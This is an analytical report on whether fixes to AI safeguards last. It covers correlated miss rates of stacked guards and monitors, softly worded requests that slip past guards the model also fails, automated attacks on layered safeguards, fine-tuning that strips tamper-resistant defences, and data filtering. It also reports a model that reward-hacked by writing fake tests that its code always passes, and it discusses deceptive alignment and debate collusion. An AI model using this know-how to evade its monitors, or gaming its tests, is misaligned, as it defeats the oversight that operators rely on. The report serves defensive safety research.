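The public record probably makes patches look less effective than they are. When a jailbreak stops working for good, journalists have nothing to report and researchers have little to publish. As with zero-days in software, the number of successful attacks does not measure how many fixes failed. UK AISI's testers need only one new route into each system, so their record of breaking every system they tested is compatible with many successful fixes.

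Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the share of reported jailbreaks that still fail a year after the fix, both in their original form and in altered versions. OpenAI may well have the data to calculate this, since it says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. The short-lived prompts of 2023 are no substitute for this figure, since many of them may have disappeared because people lost interest, not because a patch stopped them.

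Some failures also go unreported. Shen and colleagues found one group of jailbreaks that took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing them had asked others not to post them publicly, so that developers would not notice. Anyone with a working jailbreak for Fable 5 today would have the same reason to keep it private.

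## Whether stacked layers fail together and what they cost

UK AISI partly credits extra layers of safeguards with making leading systems slower to break, but its attack times don't show how much each layer adds. The usual case for stacking assumes that the layers' miss rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes people for recommending layers without working out how much each one helps. Three studies from 2026 measured this and got rather different results.

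### The joint miss rate of two layers

Let M₁ equal 1 when the first layer misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second layer. The miss rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of M₁ and M₂. The joint miss rate is the average of M₁M₂, because this product is 1 only when both layers miss. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

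joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance.

The correlation φ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)).

If the pharmacy's two layers each miss 10 percent and their misses are unrelated, φ is 0 and the joint miss rate is 1 percent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 for pairs of AI judges. At that value the second term is 0.43 × 0.09, or 0.0387, which raises the joint miss rate to about 4.9 percent.

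A low φ can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1 percent of harmful requests and the other misses 10 percent, including everything the better layer misses. The weaker layer then catches nothing extra, yet φ is only about 0.30, the highest value possible with those miss rates.

The formula also requires both layers to judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that when one layer rewrites the prompt, the next layer receives a different input, so testing the two layers separately may not predict how they behave together.

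### How false refusals add up

If any layer can block a request, and the layers' false alarms are unrelated, the false refusal rate of the stack is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ),

where each f is one layer's own rate. Five layers at 1 percent each would block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent, of harmless requests. In a million harmless requests that is about 49,000 refusals, compared with 10,000 for a single layer. If all five layers wrongly flagged the same requests, the total would stay at 10,000. Overlap between layers therefore reduces false refusals even as it weakens protection.

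A developer can keep the total share of harmless requests wrongly flagged at 1 percent by raising every layer's threshold, but each layer then misses more harmful requests. The guard in the earlier bell-curve example misses 10 percent of harmful requests when it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. For two copies of it to stay within 1 percent together, each could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent, and would then miss about 15 percent of harmful requests.

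| Arrangement, with 1 percent of harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|
| One guard | 10.0% |
| Two guards, unrelated misses | 2.3% |
| Two guards, φ = 0.43 | 7.8% |
| Two guards, identical misses | 15.1% |

These figures assume that the two guards' false alarms are unrelated. Once the correlation between their misses (φ) rises above about 0.6, the pair does worse than one guard.

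If the system instead refuses only when both layers flag a request, false refusals fall to 0.01 percent, but the system misses 19 percent of harmful requests, assuming each layer is back at its original threshold and their errors are unrelated. Developers who use a second classifier to review the first one's flags therefore set the first to flag requests more readily, as Anthropic does with its probe.

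### Monitors that miss what the model answers

The model's own refusals are a layer too, and a monitor adds protection only when it catches a request that the model would have answered. Karne tested this with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. A language model wrote two more versions of each request, so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma 4 31B and counted a version as answered if any of the eight complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

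Four guards that read only the text and three monitors that read Gemma's activations judged the same requests. All seven flagged fewer requests as the wording became softer, and all were worse at catching the requests that Gemma answered than those it refused. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. The best monitor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of these, and the worst, Llama Guard 3, missed 321. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer to 86 percent of the 344, so the softer wording had not simply made the requests harmless.

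Karne does not report φ between Gemma and the monitors, but the recall figures for the indirect versions are enough to estimate it. The estimate is about 0.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.2 to 0.3 for the other text guards, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the monitors that read Gemma's activations. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses the model's calculations, but that reuse also seems to make it more likely to miss what the model misses.

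The likely reason is that the model and the monitors all treat bluntness as a sign of harm. Gemma's internal signal for harm weakened as the wording softened, and so did the one inside Qwen3Guard, a separate text guard. Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that distinguishes blunt requests from indirect ones, without changing the text. Before the shift, the guard flagged 26 percent of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Afterward, it flagged all of them. With a direction learned only from harmless requests, it flagged 96 percent. The experiment covered only one guard, but it is fairly direct evidence that bluntness alone can change whether a guard flags a request.

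Stacking the monitors did little to solve this. With each monitor at its own 1 percent threshold, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best monitor alone. But that pair flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116 requests when Karne allowed it the same rate. When the whole stack could flag no more than 1 percent of harmless prompts, the best pair let through 163 requests and all seven monitors together let through 184, both worse than the best monitor alone. These stacks flagged a request if any monitor did. Averaging two monitors' scores instead beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133 requests.

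Correlation among the monitors explains only part of this. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than unrelated monitors would, but even if the best pair's misses had been unrelated, it would still have let through 149 requests, barely better than 153. Most of the benefit disappeared when the monitors had to share the false-alarm budget and raise their thresholds. Karne set both monitors in a pair to flag harmless prompts at the same rate, so a weak monitor used as much of the budget as a strong one. An uneven split might have done better.

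Retraining helped much more than stacking. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, resetting its threshold each time. The second column of the table covers 105 indirect requests that Gemma answered. The last column gives average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with harmful-sounding words flagged | Recall on other sources |
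|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guard) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |
| The same, plus 1,350 hard harmless examples | 91.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44.1% |

The hard examples were harmless requests that sound harmful, which are commonly used to correct a guard that flags too much. They barely reduced the false alarms and wiped out the other patch's gain on other sources, though not on held-out requests from Karne's own collection. Karne attributes this to the examples being mostly indirect, which taught the guard to treat indirect wording as safe.

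A more careful version used harmless requests containing harmful-sounding words, again at all three levels of bluntness, and penalised the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless text. This guard flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless requests in the fourth column and kept most of the gain on other sources, where its recall was 52.4 percent.

### How many layers a stack is worth

Karne's monitors all work by learning what harmful text looks like. Yang compared layers that have less in common, in systems where a language model acts as an agent and can take actions such as deleting files or changing a database. A fixed list of 174 text patterns and one or more AI judges can block each action before it runs. Yang collected verdicts from the pattern list and four judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

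Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would miss the same share. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers, the number is

n = ln P / ln g.

For two layers that each miss 10 percent, a joint miss rate of 1 percent gives n = 2 and a joint rate of 10 percent gives n = 1. The joint rate of 4.9 percent from the earlier example gives about 1.3, so the second layer adds roughly a third as much as an independent one would. When the layers differ in quality, n stays above 1 even if the weaker one adds nothing. For example, n is 1.33 for the layers that miss 1 and 10 percent when their misses overlap completely. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value alongside each result.

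| Stack | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two judges | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule list and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |

Pairing judges from different companies was not much better. GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek model was equivalent to 1.26 layers on the two collections of actions that both judged.

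A layer's own accuracy also poorly predicted how much it added to a stack. For each combination of three of the four judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an extra layer caught. In total across the four combinations, the remaining judge caught 22 and the rule list caught 86. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule list's own misses by 20 percent, but the three-judge stacks already stopped every additional action it caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions but still caught nine that the judges had let through. This fits the prediction that some layers add overhead but no coverage, and shows that testing a layer alone will not identify them.

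Results also depend on how a study counts referrals to a human. GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if referrals counted as catches and 9.8 percent if they counted as misses, and switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The table counts referrals as misses, which is right for a company with nobody to review them.

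The rule list had some advantages in this test because all three collections came from the project that wrote the rules. The project had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when another exposed gaps, and the list missed only about 6 percent of dangerous actions in each of those two. In the third, which covered cloud systems and similar infrastructure, it missed 53 percent. Even if its mistakes are independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the partner misses. Every layer missed most of the 558 risky commands collected by another team, and the overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang's formal test of whether the rule list and the judges were independent was inconclusive. The main data therefore show no detectable correlation, but they do not establish independence.

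### Seven safeguards under attack

Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two old open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, with an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. Most of the clear results come from Vicuna, because the attack rarely succeeded against Llama 2.

They tested seven safeguards: a guard model, two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a request and goes with the majority. They ran the attack three times on each of 100 harmful tasks against each safeguard. It succeeded in 74 percent of attempts against Vicuna with no safeguard, 65 percent against the voting method and 3 percent against the guard model. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

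Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked whether the attack succeeded on the same tasks against different safeguards. They found no sign that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond those of the model and the tasks. For the 15 pairs without the guard, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard also correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair exceeded that baseline by more than 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Pairs with the guard fell far below the baseline because the guard stopped nearly every attack, leaving few successes to correlate.

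These correlations cannot go into the formula for the joint miss rate, because each safeguard faced prompts designed specifically to beat it. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, four of the seven returned Vicuna's original answer nearly every time. Two of them never intervened, so their failures matched perfectly. A developer who had only that correlation might look for a more complicated cause, such as a common flaw.

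Attacking the safeguards together gave a better measure of their combined value than testing each one separately. Without the guard, the other six together let 57 percent of attempts succeed, compared with 65 percent for the best of them alone. Testing each separately and counting only the tasks on which all six failed would have predicted 47 percent. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards as units, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack of seven let 2 percent of attempts succeed, compared with 3 percent for the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

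Harmless requests suffered much more. The researchers gave Vicuna 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful tasks.

| Vicuna with | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|
| No safeguard | 8% |
| Either text filter | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% |
| Voting method | 20% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% |
| Guard model | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39% |
| All seven, predicted from the separate tests | 60% |
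| All seven, predicted if their refusals were unrelated | 81% |
| All seven, measured | 83% |

When tested alone, the safeguards refused some of the same prompts, so their refusals covered only 60 prompts instead of about 81. But the full stack refused those 60 and 23 more that no safeguard had refused alone. The system prompt and the voting method both change what the model writes, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. This is good evidence for the prediction that changing one layer alters what the others do. It also means a developer cannot estimate a stack's false refusals by testing each part and adding up the results.

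Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this, because most of their requests have nothing to do with harmful tasks. Still, adding six more safeguards to the guard brought no measurable extra protection and raised refusals of the same harmless prompts from 26 to 83 percent.

Relying on the guard alone would also have been risky, because its strength against one kind of attack did not carry over to another. A second automated attack succeeded against it 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the first, even though the second made about one-thirtieth as many tries.

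### Why the three studies disagree

The presence of an attacker accounts for much of the difference. Yang's rule list worked well beside a judge on actions that nobody had written to avoid its patterns. An attacker who knew the patterns could avoid all of them, leaving only the judge as a defense. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters failed similarly. It uses no neural network, so it works quite differently from the guard and probes, but it stopped none of the adapted prompts in the main test. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) of FAR.AI report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that an attack designed for a whole pipeline can also succeed where ordinary attacks fail, although they still consider layering a sound principle.

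Failures can also be highly correlated because some requests are hard for every layer, even when the layers have no flaw in common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 harmful requests are so obvious that both of the pharmacy's layers always catch them. The other 20 are hard, and each layer independently misses half of them. Each layer then misses 10 of the 100, and 5 requests get past both. That gives a φ of 0.44, almost exactly the median that Yang measured for two judges. Yang cites older work by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together.

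Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that difficulty accounts for 71 percent of the association between safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34 percent on Llama 2. Yang's estimates for the judges range from 32 to 62 percent, depending on which other layers are used to define a difficult action. The rest of the association does not necessarily come from a shared mechanism. The strongest evidence for such a mechanism is Karne's activation experiment, in which changing the suspected cue directly also changed the guard's verdict.

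The right fix depends on why the layers fail together. If two layers rely on the same false cue, the developer can replace one with a layer that works differently or retrain them not to rely on it. If some requests are hard to recognise, a different kind of layer may do no better, and clearer policies or more information about the conversation might help more.

### Defences that interfere with each other

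A safeguard that changes the model's weights can also worsen a problem it was not meant to address. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied 32 language models, each with a defence against harmful content, bias or leaks of private data. They compared each model with its original version on risks that the defence did not target. The risk changed significantly in 77.1 percent of 166 comparisons. Most of these changes were increases, and some risks more than doubled.

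Mild tests could miss this, because a model could look safer when researchers questioned it directly yet leak more when they tried to extract its training data. For four of the increases, Meng and colleagues gave the original model a similar amount of ordinary training instead of the defence, and the increase did not appear, so the defences were probably responsible. The researchers then identified neurons that seemed to push the two risks in opposite directions and kept the associated weights fixed while they trained the defence. In five cases, this offset between 35 and 196 percent of the increase in the other risk. A figure above 100 percent means that the risk fell below its original level.

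Each of these models had only one defence, so the study measures the side effects of single patches, not of a stack. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes of conflict between defences. A later defence can change the whole model and overwrite what an earlier one taught it, or it can remove something the earlier one relies on. For example, an owner can mark a model by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, which helps identify stolen copies. Training the model to resist manipulated inputs can weaken the trigger and destroy the mark.

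Duddu and colleagues turned these causes into a few questions a developer can answer without running an experiment. They used the answers to predict whether defences would conflict. Giving conflicting and compatible combinations equal weight, the method scored 90 percent on eight combinations from earlier research and 86 percent on 30 new ones. A simpler rule, which predicts conflict only when a developer applies the defences at the same stage, scored 40 and 36 percent, worse than guessing.

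The new combinations were tested on small image classifiers, so the scores may not carry over to chat assistants, though the causes probably do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that later rounds of harmless training weakened a model's refusals, which is a form of overwriting. Another round of refusal training could also change the signals that a probe reads from a model's activations. These conflicts are less of a concern for a separate filter that only blocks text.

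### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Some researchers hope to apply defence in depth to the methods that shape a model's aims, as well as to the filters around it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

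Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. These include a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training, and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. Three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide training;
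- the same method with ratings from an AI;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three fit into the way companies already train models, and all depend on a supervisor who can judge an answer more easily than produce one. Combining them may therefore give less protection than you would expect from three layers.

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, look like a better combination. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the systems colluded. Collusion would not affect representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations directly, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Both techniques could still fail if the model's good behaviour did not carry over from training.

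The analysis is a set of judgements based on published research, not a measurement. It does not estimate how likely each failure condition is, and two techniques that share five very unlikely ones might still back each other up well. Some judgements are also unsettled. For one technique, the paper's table and discussion are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion are problems. The analysis is more useful as a list of what to test than as an estimate of how strongly these techniques would fail together.

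### When a correlated layer is still worth adding

Correlation reduces the value of a second layer but does not eliminate it. Alotaibi and Ahmed express the reduction in missed requests as

p₁ × (1 − the share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses).

A second layer adds protection whenever it catches something the first one missed. Two of Yang's judges each missed about 10.5 percent of dangerous actions, and together they missed 5.2 percent. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only 1.1 percent together, but the second judge still halved the number of dangerous actions that got through. For an agent that can delete a company's database, that reduction could easily justify the cost of another judge.

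Whether a second layer is worthwhile elsewhere depends on how rare and how serious the harm is. Suppose that 100 of a million requests to the pharmacy's assistant are harmful, and that each of two layers misses 10 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If the layers' misses are correlated with a φ of 0.43 and their false alarms are independent, the second layer catches about five more harmful requests and refuses about 9,900 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,900 extra refusals for each extra harmful request caught. A company might accept this for requests about biological weapons but not for questions about cold medicine.

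The pharmacy would probably gain more from a different kind of check. Ordinary code could compare any dose in the assistant's reply with the maximum on the label and block the reply if the dose was higher. It would miss the question about intervals unless someone also programmed it to calculate the daily total. But the customer's politeness would not affect the result, and the code would be unlikely to block a reply that kept to the label.

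## How to tell a removed failure from a deferred one

If complaints stop after the pharmacy publishes its dosing rule, the assistant may have stopped approving large doses, or it may be that nobody has yet asked in a way that gets round the rule. Four tests can help the staff tell these cases apart.

### Four tests

The easiest test is to reword the request without changing its intent. Testers write many versions of the question that caused the failure, some vaguer, some more polite, some asking about intervals instead of tablets. If the failure returns in any of them, the fix was tied to the wording. The versions should vary widely, since Karne found hundreds of requests that a model refused when they were blunt and answered when they were softer. Testers also need harmless questions in the same styles, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question about tablets would pass.

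If the assistant fails on a share p of all rewordings, the chance of seeing no failures in n random rewordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after 300 clean results, testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but only for the kinds of wording they sampled.

A second test is to remove the patch and ask the original question again. If the failure returns, its cause is still there. This is easy with a prompt rule, a classifier or a session cap, but nobody can switch off refusal training. If the failure doesn't return, another layer may be catching it, so testers should record what every layer does, or switch the others off too. They also need to know how often the failure occurred before the patch, because removing a patch that never had any effect won't change the result.

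The third test can detect faults that later training has hidden. Engineers train a copy of the model a little further, then check for the failure. The new data can be unrelated to the failure, such as encyclopedia articles, or adverse, meaning examples of the bad behaviour itself. A failure that returns after unrelated training must have been in the weights already, since nothing in the data taught it. Adverse training needs a comparison, because enough bad examples will teach almost any model to misbehave. The best comparison is a model that never had the ability. If that model needs 10,000 training steps to learn what the patched model recovers in 100, the patched model already had most of the ability.

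Finally, developers can leave the patch off the next model and check whether the failure still occurs. Unlike the other tests, which examine only the current system, this one checks whether the process that produced the failure has changed. It is slow, and a new model differs from the old one in so many ways that the failure may disappear by chance and return one version later.

A clear failure on any of these tests shows deferral. Passing all of them is evidence of removal, but that evidence is only as good as the testing. The pharmacy can reword questions and delete its own rule, and repeat both tests when it rents a newer model, but it has to rely on the AI company for the training test.

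### OpenAI's goblins

These tests can be tried on a harmless quirk in OpenAI's models that is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 showed a larger rise, and OpenAI investigated a second time.

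The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, with a system prompt that asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the rest. OpenAI then took replies the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those with and without the creatures on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets, which shows how widespread the bias was but not how large.

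The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks reused data helped spread the habit. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's replies as examples for supervised training, which strengthened the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

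OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality had merely deferred the problem, though anyone who looked only at the drop in March might have thought it was solved.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause of the model's habit of mentioning creatures, so the company added a rule to the instructions for Codex. Willison (2026) quotes the rule, which bans mentioning six named creatures, or any others, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for people who want the creature mentions back. OpenAI gives no counts with and without the rule, but publishing the command makes little sense unless the habit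 is still in the weights. The rule, which OpenAI presents as a mitigation, therefore defers the failure.

The general clause about other creatures should help the rule pass a rewording test, since a ban on goblins alone would have allowed ogres. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgement. A model that obeys the rule might still use a whimsical metaphor where a plain sentence would do.

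To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes can only be tested on a model trained after them, and OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5. The review of verbal tics, which runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer and gives no figures for goblins. OpenAI's explanation is convincing and the failure was probably removed, but whether the fix held is unknown.

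That test would give the new model and GPT-5.5 the same prompts, both without the rule, and compare two rates that the review distinguishes: the share of replies that contain a creature, and the share in which a reader judges the creature out of place. The second rate matters more because OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that discarded every example with an animal in it could lower the first rate by making the model worse at writing about animals.

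### How far a trained habit spreads

The goblins also prompted a laboratory study of why some habits stay with the persona that learned them and others spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models to mention goblins, flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason more briefly. They taught each habit under one system prompt and then tested it under others. Their measure of narrowness is

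Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

One model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0 percent of replies under that prompt and 39.4 percent under the others, a difference (Δ) of 16.6 points. Habits spread less to other prompts when the training prompt evoked a persona further from the model's usual one. Across 120 trained models, the correlation between that distance and how narrowly the habit was confined to the training prompt was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

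Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. Flattery learned under a persona spread more widely when the model had already learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, and Δ fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A developer who tests how far a habit spreads therefore can't assume that the result will hold after another round of training.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit where a habit appears. During training, they penalised the model for changing its replies under the default prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0 percent. A company could use this method to keep a quirk for people who choose a personality and make it rare for everyone else. If the company wanted to remove the quirk entirely, the method would be a form of deferral, because the model would still have it.

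In reinforcement learning, the same penalty came closer to prevention. A model trained without it learned to write a fake test that its own code would always pass, and did so in 42 to 55 percent of replies, depending on the prompt. The penalty kept that rate to at most 0.2 percent, even under the training prompt. Accuracy on coding problems under that prompt rose from 38.0 to 44.2 percent with the penalty, compared with 45.4 percent without it. The researchers did not have to detect the cheating or change the reward. But this experiment used one small model and one loophole.

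### Knowledge that a model never learned

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward, but a model picks up dangerous knowledge from ordinary text during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. Developers can try to suppress that knowledge later, which researchers call unlearning, or leave out the text that contains it from the start. Further training distinguishes the two fairly well, because suppressed knowledge tends to come back quickly, while a model that never had it must learn it from the beginning.

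O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on versions filtered to keep out biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. A program checked every document for terms on a list, and the stricter filter removed any document with at least two of them. In the final stage of training, a milder filter passed those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones the classifier labeled dangerous.

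Filtered models were compared with models trained by circuit breaking, a method that teaches a finished model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. Both kinds of model showed little of the unwanted knowledge in ordinary tests, but they failed under different conditions.

| Test | Filtered pretraining | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text | Knowledge stayed low | Knowledge came back quickly |
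| Further training on the unwanted biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Training on the biology plus a passage in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The first row is the clearest evidence of deferral. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods of protecting models from such tampering also fail within several hundred training steps, and often sooner. The filtered models withstood training on about 305 million tokens of text on the subject the filter had removed.

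The third row shows that a model that never learned a fact can still use it when a search tool or a user supplies it. Models with both methods resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one, but even they failed against someone who both retrained the model and supplied a passage containing the fact.

Knowledge is also hard to test for. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers had to discard questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A developer who skipped this step could mistake a model's good guesses for knowledge and conclude that a filter had failed.

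*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models worse at tasks about viral proteins but did not affect their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering takes little computing, less than 1 percent of the total for training the language models, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But it disadvantages people with legitimate reasons to ask about the missing subject. In the final stage of training, the strict filter, which relied on a word list, removed 9.36 percent of documents, and the milder one, which added a classifier, removed 4.96 percent. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of what the word list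 removed. A company that hosts its own model could partly make up for the lost knowledge by giving trusted researchers access to a database of the missing facts, since the model can still use information it is given.

A filter has to be right before training starts, because correcting it afterwards means training a new model. Filtering also works for only some failures. The pharmacy's assistant needs to know which doses are dangerous so it can warn people about them. A developer also couldn't stop it from approving those doses by removing the documents about agreeing with customers, because there is no such set of documents.

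### Defences that erode under continued training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the adverse training test for as long as they like, so many researchers have tried to build defences that survive it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six of these defences to four open-weight models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples. Each run went through the examples three times, in 3,375 steps. The training was repeated at three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, giving 72 runs on defended models. The researchers also attacked undefended versions in the same way for comparison.

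All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, models with six different defences finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528.

These defences erode because developers build them to withstand only limited changes. Some train the model to stay safe when its weights or activations change slightly, and others simulate a short attack and prepare the model for it. Neither kind works once an attacker changes the model more than the developer planned for, and the attacker chooses how much to change it after seeing the finished model. One of the six defences came from research on unlearning, and it eroded like the other five.

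The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model began with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, and ended one run at 0.378. On another model with VAA, harmfulness rose while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. A model damaged in this way would be less useful to attackers and to everyone else.

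Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful examples, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. The study also did not include data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used roughly six times as many training examples, counting repeats, which suggests that filtering lasts longer. The models, data and measures differed, though. An attacker could also train for more than the 10,000 steps they tested, so their result supports removal only up to that point.

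### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack-related material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, before releasing it, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot bases its claim of reduced hacking skills on scores from its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's frank account of the removal unusual for a model launch.

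| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, but the cuts lowered it by 9.5, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the gain. The rest probably came from general training in programming, since a model that can find and fix a fault in code has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

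The result does not fairly test filtered pretraining. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so cuts to the later training data could not remove what K3 had already learned from its original data. Further training on the missing material might also recover the lost points, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try it.

K3.1 Pro still writes code very well. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. To measure how much the cuts hurt ordinary programmers, we would also need the Terminal-Bench score of the version trained without those cuts. The harm is more obvious for security staff who attack their own systems to find weaknesses, because they lose the same 9.5 points as a criminal. The criminal can switch to DeepSeek's model, which scores higher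 and is also free to download.

### When deferral is the right choice

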